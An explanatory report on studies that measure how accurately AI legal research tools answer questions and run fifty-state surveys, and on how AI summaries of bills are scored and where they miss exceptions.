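Westlaw and Lexis+ AI, the two dominant US legal research platforms, accurately answered between 42% and 65% of the questions in two tests by Stanford researchers. The first, from 2024, used single research questions. The second, published in 2026, covered the platforms' tools for comparing all fifty states. Smaller vendors' products did better in a third study, outscoring a group of lawyers, but most of these products did worse on questions that involved more than one state.

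### Single research questions in 2024

Magesh and colleagues put their 202 questions to Lexis+ AI and to two products from Thomson Reuters, the company that owns Westlaw. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research searches court decisions, statutes and regulations. Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles about legal practice by the company's own lawyers.

| Result, spring 2024 | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
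|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 19% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | about 18% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did when it answered from memory. The paper gives Westlaw's accuracy as 42% in its introduction and 41% in its results.

About 21% of Lexis+ AI's complete answers and 44% of Westlaw's contained a hallucination. These errors are more worrying than refusals, because a lawyer can see that a refusal is useless and move on.

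Lexis+ AI and Westlaw tended to fail for different reasons. Both tools list the documents their searches return, so the researchers could compare these with the answers. Poor search contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. Westlaw often found useful documents but misread them. One of its answers cited *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who takes back the collateral on a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the loan money, but the Supreme Court held the opposite in that case.

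Westlaw's answers also included rules from overruled decisions without citing those decisions. The researchers suspect that the tool wrote its answer first and added citations afterwards, leaving out any case that Westlaw's own system had flagged as no longer good law. If so, the overruled rule stayed in the answer, but readers didn't see the flagged citation that would have warned them about it.

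The tools were better at spotting mistakes in the question. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw often corrected questions based on a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that careless government conduct can violate due process.

These rates don't show how often the tools fail in everyday use, because the researchers chose hard questions to test whether searching first had solved hallucination. Many of the questions were about court decisions, including conflicts between federal appeals courts, so the results are also weak evidence of how well the tools read a state code.

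### What the vendors claimed and how they replied

LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive had said that searching first "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". According to Magesh and colleagues, neither company had provided clear evidence for these claims.

The first version of the study, published in May 2024, had no results for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research because Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access. In a statement that infoDOCKET reprinted, the company objected that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI to research primary law, "which is not its intended use". LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that the executive's "nearly zero" remark was about AI-Assisted Research, the product missing from the study.

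Both objections were fair. But Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to AI-Assisted Research, which hallucinated on a third of the questions, nearly twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

Thomson Reuters responded that its own tests found the Westlaw product about 90% accurate "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). Mike Dahn, Westlaw's head of product management, encouraged customers to compare the product's accuracy with that of its rivals.

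The grading of incomplete answers explains only part of the gap between 90% and 42%. Even if every incomplete answer had counted as accurate, Westlaw would have scored 67% on the Stanford questions. The rest of the gap must come from easier questions, more lenient grading or both. The 90% figure may be a fair average for customers' questions, but a lawyer with a hard question can't rely on it.

LexisNexis disputed the study but also used it in its marketing. Its chief product officer said that the company's own data suggested "a much lower rate of hallucination", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis promoted the finding that Lexis+ AI was accurate more than three times as often as the Thomson Reuters product, by which it meant Ask Practical Law AI. The 65% figure is for a version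 of Lexis+ AI that LexisNexis replaced after the test.

### AI tools and lawyers in 2025

Vals AI's *VLAIR*, published in October 2025, compared AI tools with lawyers. Law firms supplied 200 research questions on US federal and state law, along with model answers, and Vals AI later dropped one question because of an error. In July 2025 it gave the questions to ChatGPT and three specialized products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions without generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians then graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

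Each answer got up to three points for accuracy, three for the authority of its sources and two for being clear and ready to share. Vals AI weighted these parts as follows:

Score = 50% × accuracy + 40% × authority + 10% × presentation

The scores don't show what share of the answers were correct. A correct, clear answer that cited slightly weaker sources, and so earned two of three points for sources, would score about 87% (50 + 26.7 + 10). A wrong answer that cited the right sources in clear prose could still get 50%.

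The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT was as accurate as the specialized products, at 80%, but scored six points below their average for its sources. The lawyers may have lost points because their short answers sometimes left out parts of the reference answer. The lawyers still did better than the AI products on four of the ten types of question.

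The lawyers had an advantage on a question about California law. It asked whether someone could cancel a deal or claim triple damages if a "sponsor" sold through an unlicensed "broker". The lawyers recognized this as the language of financial deals, found the right section of the state's Corporations Code and got full marks. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, and some of them took the question to be about real estate.

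Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction. Only ChatGPT did as well on these as on the others. Only one question required a survey of all fifty states, and it asked how many of them required hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. The model answer named Colorado, Maryland and New York, as of March 2025, and added that Colorado's program would end on July 1.

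Counsel Stack timed out on this question, and Alexi relied on an incomplete summary instead of checking the states' laws. None of the specialized products found all three states. ChatGPT named the two states whose laws were still in force when Vals AI collected the answers in July, but its only source was an article. The lawyers scored 55%. One question isn't enough to establish how good any of them are at fifty-state surveys, but this one shows that a survey's correct answer can change quickly.

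The products in this study may be better than average. Vendors chose whether to take part and could withdraw their results before publication, and Vals AI has a customer relationship with at least one of them. The study did not include Westlaw or Lexis+ AI. The questions also specified the jurisdiction to search, which a user might not know.

### Fifty-state surveys of unemployment law

Afane and colleagues tested the two platforms' fifty-state survey tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions from LaborBench about unemployment insurance, made up of 40 different questions, each repeated for many states. They also tested STARA, a tool from their own lab at Stanford. Their paper appeared in March 2026 but cites the vendors' advertising from 2025, so the results probably describe the 2025 versions of the products.

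| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | False "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 596 |
| Lexis+ AI | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 97 |
| STARA | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 181 |

Westlaw answered "yes" to roughly seven questions in ten, so it missed few provisions but reported many that didn't exist. Lexis+ AI named few states and was usually right about those, but it missed 71% of the provisions in the answer key. In Hariri and Ho's test, a system that searched the law once and used models from 2024 had an accuracy of 0.66, slightly better than either commercial tool. Afane and colleagues label 0.66 as the best earlier result, but it matches the average of the five models.

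One of the 40 questions clearly shows the difference between the tools. Some states let employers make a voluntary payment into the unemployment fund to lower their tax rate. The Labor Department listed 28 such states.

| System | States found, out of 28 | Other states named | Other states that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 24 | 16 | 0 |
| Lexis+ AI | 8 | 0 | – |
| STARA | 24 | 1 | 0 |

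One of Westlaw's 16 errors was to describe a voluntary payment program in Tennessee, which has none. Westlaw reported that employers there had to make any voluntary payments within 120 days of the start of the rate year and generally couldn't get the money back. It cited a real section of the Tennessee code, but that section contains neither rule nor any reference to voluntary payments. A lawyer who trusted these details could wrongly advise a client to use the program.

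Afane and colleagues conclude that both commercial tools did worse than a system that always answers "yes". This comparison is harder to make because the paper gives that system's F1 as both 73% and 0.67. STARA's results imply that only about 40% of the answers in the original key were "yes", which would make the F1 about 0.57. Lexis+ AI scored below that, but Westlaw did not. On accuracy, Lexis+ AI did better than a system that always answers "no", which would be right about 60% of the time, and Westlaw did worse.

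In *The Abundance of Reports and Incapacity of States*, Ho, Karthik and colleagues (2026) describe the commercial tools as worse than "effectively random chance". That is too strong, because a coin flip would be right half the time and both tools are right more often.

### Can a state take food stamp debts out of unemployment benefits?

SNAP, the food benefits program formerly called food stamps, sometimes pays a household too much. One of the 40 questions was whether a state may recover that money by deducting it from a recipient's unemployment benefits. To answer "yes", a tool needs to find a law that connects the two programs.

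The correct answer for Alabama is "yes", because section 25-11-14 of its code authorizes the state to "deduct and withhold from any unemployment compensation" what the person owes. STARA found the section and cited it in a short answer. Westlaw also answered "yes", but it added other, irrelevant provisions. Lexis+ AI left Alabama off its list of states, which the researchers counted as a "no".

Alaska has no such law, but Westlaw answered "yes" and cited four provisions:

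- a statute on deducting child support from unemployment benefits
- a statute on arrangements between states for paying unemployment benefits
- a statute on recovering unemployment benefits that the state paid by mistake
- a regulation on collecting food stamp debts within the food stamp program.

The four provisions Westlaw cited are real, and each covers part of the question, but none authorizes the deduction. Westlaw's answer used the child support statute to show that Alaska could make deductions when a law allowed them, and treated that as evidence that it could make this one. A reader would have to open all four to discover the mistake. Westlaw made 20 errors of this kind on the food stamp question alone.

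Michigan law lets the unemployment agency share information with the federal department that runs the food stamp program, and STARA mistook this for permission to deduct money.

Lexis+ AI named only three states. Afane and colleagues count all three as correct, but the answer they print for New Hampshire cites a section on help for people starting a business and contains the caveat that the statute "does not explicitly address" food stamp debts. New Hampshire does have the authority, according to the Labor Department's list, so the tool got credit for a correct answer with the wrong citation. Under Magesh and colleagues' stricter scheme, this answer would probably count as a hallucination.

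### How the wording and search mode changed the answers

Westlaw's survey tool accepted questions of up to 300 characters, about two sentences, while Lexis+ AI accepted up to 5,000. The researchers gave Lexis+ AI and STARA the full background from the benchmark but had to cut it drastically for Westlaw.

Westlaw's character limit hardly mattered for some questions. But one question, which asked whether a state's rules on farm workers differed from the federal rule, came with more than 1,500 characters of background explaining what counts as a farm, which jobs count as farm labor and how large a difference matters. Westlaw received only the federal thresholds and a short instruction on when to answer "true". Afane and colleagues also note that they could not test some complex questions on Westlaw because of the limit.

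Shortening the prompts may have changed at least one question. The full prompt in the paper asks whether the state's unemployment law has provisions specifically on drugs and alcohol. The shortened version for Westlaw asks whether the state looks at employers other than the most recent one when it disqualifies people for gross misconduct. This could be a printing error, but if Westlaw received that prompt, the researchers graded its answers against the answer key for a different question.

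Lexis+ AI's answer could depend on how many states the user asked about at once. The tool could survey all fifty states or search up to three. The researchers compared the two modes on 24 questions about whether states exclude certain public workers, such as elected officials and members of the National Guard, from unemployment insurance. The two modes gave different answers to 12 of the questions, including seven of the eight about the National Guard.

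The three-state search was more accurate than the full survey (83% against 66%), so about eight of the twelve changes corrected an error and four introduced one. A lawyer could therefore use the smaller search to recheck the most important states, but would still have to find out which answer was right when the two differed.

A tool can be consistent without being accurate. Westlaw gave identical answers in both modes because it answered "yes" to all 24 questions, and "yes" was wrong for seven of them.

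### How STARA reads a state code

In *What Is the Law?*, Surani, Gailmard and colleagues describe STARA, a system they designed for exhaustive surveys. The systems in the previous section retrieve a few promising provisions and answer from those. STARA instead uses a language model to check every provision that passes a broad keyword filter, one at a time, against the user's criteria.

This works only if the model can understand each provision on its own, but many provisions make no sense alone. For example, one paragraph of the Colorado statute on retirement payments begins, "The prorated weekly amount of a pension". The paragraph has no verb and doesn't indicate whether the state adds this amount to a person's unemployment benefits or subtracts it.

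STARA prepares the code in three steps:

1. It splits the text into its smallest numbered parts and records where each one belongs in the code.
2. It regroups these parts into pieces of about 1,000 words. In the researchers' experiments, pieces shorter than 100 words often lacked context, and those longer than 2,000 were too complex for the model to read reliably.
3. It attaches any text from elsewhere in the code that the model needs to understand the piece.

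For the Colorado paragraph, the third step could add the following:

| Text that STARA attaches | What it would tell the model |
|---|---|
| Headings of the parent provisions | The paragraph is part of the state's unemployment law |
| The opening words of the list | The state reduces weekly benefits by this amount |
| Definitions | Which months the "base period" covers |
| Cross-references and later conditions | Some lump-sum payments are exempt |

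Definitions are the hardest part, because they apply only within part of the code. For example, Section 41.4 of San Francisco's Administrative Code defines terms "for purposes of this Chapter 41", so STARA has to attach those definitions wherever the terms appear in Chapter 41, but not in other chapters.

Before the search begins, the language model also turns the user's question into a list of specific tests. Surani and colleagues used a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but their system found 514 federal criminal statutes that the most complete earlier survey had missed.

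STARA's drawback is that it is far slower than the commercial tools. It took about 20 minutes to answer a batch of five questions for one state, so all fifty would take more than 16 hours if it handled them one at a time. That is still much faster than the Labor Department's lawyers, who need six months for their comparison.

### What happened when the answer key was wrong

STARA gave 181 "yes" answers where the Labor Department's comparison had "no". Afane and colleagues checked each one against the state's code and concluded that STARA was right in 135 cases. Another 44 were reasoning errors, many involving expired rules like those in Michigan and Indiana. In the remaining two, STARA cited the wrong state's law.

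The paper doesn't report all the counts behind the corrected score, but they can be worked out. A precision of 0.76 means that the 181 apparent errors were 24% of STARA's "yes" answers, so it gave about 754 "yes" answers, of which 573 matched the answer key. A recall of 0.87 means that those 573 were 87% of the true "yes" cases, so there were about 659 such cases and STARA missed 86. The correction reclassifies 135 of the apparent errors as correct "yes" answers.

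| | Original answer key | Corrected answer key |
|---|---|---|
| True "yes" answers | 573 | 708 |
| False "yes" answers | 181 | 46 |
| Missed provisions | 86 | 86 |
| True "no" answers | 807 | 807 |
| Precision | 573 ÷ 754 = 0.76 | 708 ÷ 754 = 0.94 |
| Recall | 573 ÷ 659 = 0.87 | 708 ÷ 794 = 0.89 |
| Accuracy | 1,380 ÷ 1,647 = 0.84 | 1,515 ÷ 1,647 = 0.92 |

The results match the paper's corrected scores. The original accuracy comes out at 0.84 instead of the published 0.83, which rounding can explain. There is a bigger discrepancy in the number of missed provisions. The paper's text gives 69, which would make the corrected recall 0.91. The text may count only the cases in which STARA found no relevant provision, not those in which it found one and misread it.

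The largest group of omissions concerned when a state may let someone keep benefits it paid by mistake. For California, the Labor Department listed financial hardship as the only ground, but the statute quoted earlier also covers some people who were not at fault and people whose employer pressured them. Someone who relied on the department's table could wrongly tell these people that they had no grounds to ask.

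The number of omissions varied by state. Michigan had nine in only 31 questions, while Arizona and Kentucky had none. The researchers suggest that the department's lawyers missed provisions that were worded unusually or appeared in unexpected places, such as a definition.

In some of these cases, the department's lawyers may have interpreted the law differently rather than overlooked it. The researchers counted a Minnesota program as "self-employment assistance" because it pays unemployment benefits to people in training to start a business, although the state doesn't use that name. They also added Missouri to the states with an alternative way to calculate eligibility, but parts of Missouri's statute depend on a federal law from 2009.

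Recall is also less certain than precision after the correction. The researchers rechecked the cases where STARA and the department disagreed, but not those where both answered "no". Any provision that both missed is still absent from the answer key, so STARA's true recall could be lower than 0.89.

If the 135 corrections are right, about 8% of the original key was wrong, so earlier LaborBench scores also contain some false errors.

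### Was the comparison fair?

The researchers had a stake in the result. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, is an author of this comparison, LaborBench, STARA and the 2024 test of Westlaw and Lexis+ AI. The lab that built STARA also decided which of STARA's apparent errors were actually correct.

Afane and colleagues fully rechecked only STARA, so its corrected accuracy of 92% shouldn't be compared with the commercial tools' original scores of 58% and 64%. They considered Westlaw's 596 apparent errors too many to check, but they did examine all three tools' apparent false "yes" answers on three of the 40 questions. Seven of STARA's nine such answers turned out to be correct, as did three of Lexis+ AI's eight and five of Westlaw's 47.

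A full recheck would probably not change the tools' ranking. Even if all 97 of Lexis+ AI's apparent false "yes" answers were right, its accuracy would rise only to about 70%. Westlaw would need about 410 of its 596 to be right just to match STARA's uncorrected 83%, but only about one in nine was right in the sample.

STARA had other advantages. The researchers wrote keyword filters for each group of five questions and limited STARA's search to unemployment law. The commercial tools searched more widely and sometimes returned laws on job discrimination or workers' compensation instead. Westlaw also received shortened questions.

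One difference worked against STARA, which searched only statutes even though the answer key also covered other rules. Westlaw's answers cited regulations as well.

STARA therefore had a real lead on these questions, but part of it may come from the setup rather than from how it processes a statutory code. The test covered only unemployment law, so a family lawyer choosing between Westlaw and Lexis+ AI would learn more from trying both on a few questions whose answers they already know.

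### A search of all fifty codes for required reports

Ho and colleagues used STARA for a much larger survey, published in July 2026. State legislatures often require agencies to submit written reports, but nobody had counted these requirements nationwide. They searched more than 500 million words of statutes, mostly from the 2024 codes, and found 41,925 provisions that might require a total of 47,305 reports.

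A keyword search alone would return far too many provisions. To count, a provision had to require the state's executive branch to send a formal written report to state officials or the public. STARA correctly rejected a Kentucky statute stating that an executive director "shall report to the secretary", which describes who supervises the director. STARA also rejected an Iowa requirement because it applied to school districts, and a North Carolina one because the sheriff's report went to a court.

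The main check used California's own database of required reports. It listed 2,124 reports based on statutes. The researchers removed 77 whose sections were not in their copy of the code and 216 that came from bodies outside the survey's scope, such as local governments. That left 1,831. The keyword filter missed 27 of these and the language model rejected another 115:

Recall = (1,831 − 142) ÷ 1,831 = 92.2%

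A broader definition of a report raised recall to 97.1%, but it returned more than 14,000 possible reports for California, many of them routine exchanges of information. Agency staff would have had to sort through them all. The researchers chose the narrower definition for the national survey, although agencies in California and Maryland had found even the early lists too long.

The researchers couldn't use California's incomplete database to count STARA's wrong findings, because a report missing from it might still be legally required. To estimate precision, they read 200 provisions chosen at random from those that had passed the keyword filter in five other states. STARA had identified 15 of these as requirements, 14 of them correctly. It also missed one, though the researchers considered that case debatable.

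With only 15 findings, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to nearly 100%. If the precision were 14 out of 15, about 2,800 of the 41,925 provisions would be false findings. Ho and colleagues describe this check as only suggestive.

The survey also can't show whether STARA's added context makes it more accurate, because the researchers left out definitions, cross-references and parent provisions in order to search all fifty codes. STARA read each section separately, so it could list a requirement as active even if the legislature had ended it in a different section. An agency that wants to stop writing a report would need to check for such a repeal, and one that finds no entry in the survey can't assume it has nothing to file.

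## How reliable are AI summaries of statutes and bills?

Recent AI models score well on summaries of bills and other legal documents, at least when another language model grades them. Those scores don't show how often a summary leaves out an exception or describes a requirement as optional.

An AI system is less likely to invent a law or cite the wrong state's when summarizing a statute than when answering a question, because the user has already supplied the text. The main risk is that the summary omits or changes part of it. Every summary leaves things out, and an exception that affects few people is easy to cut. Small changes in wording can also alter the force of a rule. In a statute, "shall" usually imposes a duty and "may" gives a choice, so replacing "shall" with "may" can make a requirement look optional.

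A summary of a bill can also go out of date quickly. The legislature may amend the bill before passing it, and a summary of the first version could then mislead readers about the final law.

### BillSum, a test built from bills

Members of Congress introduce more than 10,000 bills a year, and state legislatures introduce tens of thousands more. The Congressional Research Service, which works for Congress, writes summaries of the federal bills. Kornilova and Eidelman (2019) counted only 23 states with human-written summaries when they published *BillSum*, the first dataset for testing how well software summarizes bills.

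BillSum pairs each bill with its official summary. It has 22,218 federal bills from 1993 to 2018 and 1,237 California bills from 2015 and 2016. Of the federal bills, 3,269 are for testing. The California summaries come from the state's Legislative Counsel. The federal bills average about 1,400 words. Most summaries are between 1,000 and 2,000 characters, or very roughly 150 to 300 words, and they hardly get longer as the bills do, so summaries of longer bills have to leave out more.

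BillSum covers only bills of 5,000 to 20,000 characters, about a fifth of all federal bills from the period. Kornilova and Eidelman left out longer bills because these often combine several large sections, which makes them harder to summarize. BillSum therefore can't show how well a system summarizes very long bills, which are probably the ones readers most need summarized.

Even the shorter bills can be hard to summarize, because many are instructions for editing an existing law. One bill in the collection would have inserted the words "with the consent of the Governor of each State" into a paragraph of the Endangered Species Act, followed by a description of the states concerned. Someone who reads only the bill can't tell what the governors would have to consent to. Without the existing law, an AI system can do little more than repeat the instruction.

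California's official summaries deal with this by explaining the existing law first and then the change. In one example, the law required bicycles ridden in the dark to have a red rear reflector, and the bill would have allowed either a reflector or a red light with a built-in reflector. A summary that described the bill as requiring a red light would present an option as a requirement, and cyclists with ordinary reflectors might think they were breaking the law.

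### Why word overlap can miss a lost condition

Kornilova and Eidelman scored summaries with ROUGE, a family of measures of how much wording a summary shares with a human-written one, called the reference. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighboring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. Each measure can be reported as an F-score, which combines precision and recall as F1 does. Precision is the share of the summary's words found in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words found in the summary.

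Suppose an invented unemployment law has this two-sentence reference summary:

"Claimants must apply for three jobs each week. Those who fail to do so lose their benefits unless ill."

An AI summary copies it but leaves out the last two words, "unless ill". All 17 of its words are in the reference, so its precision is 1. The reference has 19 words, so recall is 17 ÷ 19, or 0.89. The ROUGE-1 score is:

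F = 2 × 1 × 0.89 ÷ (1 + 0.89) ≈ 0.94

The score has barely fallen, but the summary now gives the opposite of the law's rule for sick claimants. The table compares this summary with two others.

| AI summary | Is it right? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference without "unless ill" | No, sick people would lose their benefits | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| The reference with "may lose" instead of "lose" | No, the penalty would be optional | 0.97 | 0.92 |
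| "People claiming benefits have to send off three job applications a week. Unless they are sick, skipping this costs them their payment." | Yes | 0.29 | 0.00 |

The only accurate summary gets by far the lowest scores because it uses different words from the reference summary. A developer who picked a system by its ROUGE score would choose one of the two that misstate the law.

The scores in the BillSum study itself are much lower than 0.94, but this doesn't mean most of the summaries were wrong. The programs copied whole sentences from the bills, while the official summaries often reworded the text.

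| Method | ROUGE-1, federal | ROUGE-1, California | ROUGE-2, federal | ROUGE-2, California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextRank, an older method with no training on bills | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| The researchers' combined program, trained on federal bills | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Sentences chosen by comparing them with the official summary | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

The last row estimates the best possible score from copying sentences. Even a program with access to the official summary scored only 0.45 on federal bills.

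A program trained to summarize federal bills outscored TextRank on ROUGE-1 by 6.5 points out of 100 on federal bills, but by only 3.8 on California bills. The smaller lead may be partly because California's summaries describe existing law, which the federal ones usually don't.

The way the program chose sentences could also work against exceptions. It first estimated how likely each sentence was to belong in a summary, then added sentences one at a time by this formula:

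Score = 0.7 × estimated importance − 0.3 × similarity to the sentences already chosen

The second part keeps the summary from repeating itself. But an exception often repeats the words of the rule it limits, so the program might leave it out as repetition. Kornilova and Eidelman also assumed that a good summary contains only a bill's major actions, not minor changes to the wording of an existing statute. That assumption is reasonable for a legislator deciding which bills to read, but a minor change in wording can determine whether someone qualifies for a benefit.

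### When the human summary leaves out the exception

Any score based on a reference summary also depends on the quality of that summary. One bill in BillSum limited federal funding for women's business centers to $250,000 per project year, but allowed more for centers that met certain conditions, including raising more than $250,000 from non-federal sources. The official summary, as Kornilova and Eidelman print it, gives the limit but omits the exception.

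Leaving out the exception may have been sensible in a short summary. But an AI summary that included it would score lower than one that didn't, because it would use words that aren't in the reference, even though it would be more useful to a center with large private donations.

### Scores from a language model

Researchers now often use a language model to grade summaries because it can detect when different wordings mean the same thing. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test a new model from Thomson Reuters. Each model received the full text of a bill and wrote a summary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared that summary with the official one and graded it on accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and hallucination.

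The main results, published in August 2026, combine both BillSum sets with two of the company's own tests. In one, the model states in a single sentence why someone filed a lawsuit, and in the other, it lists the facts a court relied on. The table gives the average for all four tests.

| Model | Average on four summarization tests |
|---|---|
| Thomson-1.0-Large | 90.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.4 |
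| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.1 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 89.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 87.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 82.5 |

Only two of these four tests, the BillSum sets, are about legislation. If all four count equally and the overall average is 90, the average on the BillSum sets could be anywhere from 80 to 100.

The five grades also measure very different things. If they counted equally, a summary that got half marks for completeness and full marks for everything else would still score 90 out of 100. A tenant who relied on it could miss an exception even though the summary was clear, concise and free of false statements.

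The models' scores are close together, and size seems to matter little. Qwen3.6 35B, a fairly small model, scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and much higher than Qwen3.5 397B, an earlier and far larger model. Most current models can probably write a decent summary of a medium-length bill, so a buyer would learn more from checking how each one handles exceptions than from a difference of one or two points.

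Thomson Reuters has an interest in the result, since its own model tied for first and it designed two of the four tests. Anthropic developed the grader, but this doesn't seem to have helped its Claude Sonnet 5, which came second to last.

Some models may also have been trained on the answers. Chen and colleagues warn that public tests lose value once later models train on their questions and answers. BillSum has been public since 2019, and its official summaries were public before that.

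An incomplete reference can also mislead a language model used as a grader. If the model were given only the official summary of the business center bill, and not the bill itself, it could mark the real exception as a hallucination. The next section discusses other mistakes language models make as graders.

### Checking the required points one by one

A more detailed grading method could catch a missing condition. Chen and colleagues describe one called DeCE, which Thomson Reuters researchers developed for long answers to legal questions. It divides a reference answer into information that a good answer must contain and information that is merely helpful. A language model turns the required information into a list of points and checks the answer for each one. The model also checks whether the reference answer supports the answer's claims.

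The researchers compared several scoring methods with the judgments of four legal experts. A correlation of 1 would mean that a method's scores rose and fell exactly with the experts'.

| Scoring method | Correlation with the experts |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.11 |
| One overall rating from a language model | 0.35 |
| DeCE | 0.78 |

The correlation for ROUGE-L was too weak to distinguish from chance. These results are for answers to questions, so the figures for bill summaries could differ. But the method suits legislation well. For the invented unemployment law, "people who are ill keep their benefits" would be a required point, and a summary that left out "unless ill" would fail it, no matter how many other words it shared with the reference.

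The list of required points has to be right. Experts reviewed the points that the language model had drafted and revised about 12% of them. For a bill, someone would also have to check that the list came from the bill's text and not just from an official summary, which might omit an exception.

The same paper's study with human graders provides almost no evidence about summaries. Attorneys wrote 2,009 legal requests based on how they would use AI in their daily work, then compared the responses without knowing which system had written them. Only 1% of the requests, or about 20, were for summaries, and these could have been summaries of any legal document.

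### Statutes have had less attention than court opinions

Researchers have studied summaries of court decisions much more than summaries of legislation. *A Comprehensive Survey on Legal Summarization* (Akter, Çano and colleagues, 2025) reviews 123 papers gathered in July 2024. It describes more than a dozen collections of court decisions with summaries, from countries including India, Brazil, Germany and Greece, but only four collections of legislation.

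Three of those four contain European Union documents. The fourth is BillSum, which 14 of the papers used. None consists of sections from a US state code, so a good result on any of them is only indirect evidence of how well a chatbot would summarize a section on deposits that a tenant pastes into it.

One likely reason for the difference is that courts often supply the reference summaries. Some publish press summaries with their judgments, and many decisions come with headnotes, which are short statements of the legal points decided. Researchers can collect thousands of these. A section of a state code usually has only a title, so researchers would have to pay lawyers to write the summaries.

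Results for summaries of court decisions may not apply to statutes, which contain much less text that a summary can safely omit. Court decisions recount events and explain the court's reasoning, often at length, so a summary can drop much of the repetition without changing the outcome. Akter and colleagues also report that summarization models trained on one country's legal documents often do poorly on another's, and that even two courts in Italy posed different problems.

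### Can AI shorten a whole code?

Some governments want to use AI to shorten the law itself, where an omission has more serious consequences than in a summary. A careful reader can still find an exception in the statute when a summary leaves it out, but if a legislature or agency adopts a simplified text without the exception, it is no longer law.

The boldest US example is Ohio's claim to have cut five million words of law with the help of AI. It isn't clear whether the state cut statutes or regulations. Hariri and Ho describe the deleted text as a third of the "state code", which would normally mean statutes. But they also quote Jon Husted, then Ohio's lieutenant governor, praising the chance "to use AI tools to eliminate regulations".

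Husted's words suggest that the cuts were mainly to regulations. This matters because an agency can generally repeal its own regulations, but only the legislature can repeal a statute. The size of the cut doesn't show which kind of law was cut. If five million words were a third of the total, Ohio started with about 15 million, which would be unusually large for either statutes or regulations alone. The average state in StateCodes, the collection of state law from 2023, has about 10 million words of statutes and 6 million of regulations.

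In a short account, Hariri and Ho write that Ohio "purported" to make the cuts. They don't say who reviewed the cuts, whether lawyers read every deletion, or whether the AI tool proposed new wording or only flagged text that people might remove.

Using AI to find problems in the law carries different risks from using it to rewrite the law. Italy's minister for institutional reform promoted AI as a way to find duplicate, conflicting or outdated rules, after the country had cut about 22,000 royal decrees. The US Department of Health and Human Services used AI to look for outdated or incorrect provisions in its regulations. In projects like these, a false alarm wastes some of an official's time, as long as somebody reads each provision before deleting it. But a tool that rewrites the law can introduce an error that looks like ordinary legal text.

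The number of words removed is also a poor measure of success, because harmful deletions count as progress too. Deleting Michigan's formula for benefit years before October 2000 would affect few people, if any. But deleting the "unless" clause from California's rule on overpaid benefits could leave people who had done nothing wrong owing the state money.

Hariri and Ho began their research while working with a state that wanted to use language models to simplify its unemployment insurance law. They concluded that 2024 models could help with early research but were far from reliable enough to handle simplification from start to finish. Their evidence is indirect, because they tested models on answering questions about the law, not on rewriting it. Newer models are better at legal research, but that alone doesn't show they can shorten a code without changing what it requires.

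Before adopting a simplified text, a state could test whether it changes the outcome of any case. Lawyers who hadn't worked on the new version could apply it and the old one to the same set of cases, including some covered by each exception, and compare the results. For unemployment insurance, the cases might include a claimant who was overpaid because of the agency's mistake and a bakery that employs a helper only on Saturdays.

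## Which errors can software catch?

Software is good at catching invented citations and altered quotations if it has the right text to compare them with. It is less reliable at judging whether a passage supports a claim, and it is worst at detecting what an answer leaves out.

An invented example shows why. A tenant asks an AI system what rules her landlord must follow when he raises the rent. The answer makes three claims about the state's code:

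1. The landlord must give written notice "at least 60 days before the increase" (Section 20).
2. The rent can't go up by more than "5 percent in any year" (Section 21).
3. If the notice is late, the tenant can end the lease at once (Section 22).

All three sections exist. But the legislature raised the limit in Section 21 to 8 percent in January, and Section 22 only lets a tenant put off paying the increase. Section 27, which the answer doesn't mention, exempts landlords who live in the same building from the notice rule.

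| Check | What a pass proves | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | The code has a section with that number | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Quotation | The quoted words appear in that section | Pass | Pass, in last year's text | No quotation |
| In force | That version applies on the relevant date | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Support | The cited text supports the claim | Pass | Pass | Fail |
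| Completeness | Nothing is missing that would change the outcome | Fail | – | – |

The first claim is the hardest to catch. It quotes current law exactly and cites a section that supports it, but it is wrong for a tenant whose landlord lives downstairs.

### Does the section exist, and do the quoted words match?

Software can check that a section exists by looking up its number in a copy of the code. Curran and colleagues found that language models seldom invent whole laws, so this check catches few errors. It can also miss a repealed section, because the number may stay in the code after the rule is removed. In one collection of Canadian legislation, some documents contain only a note that they were repealed.

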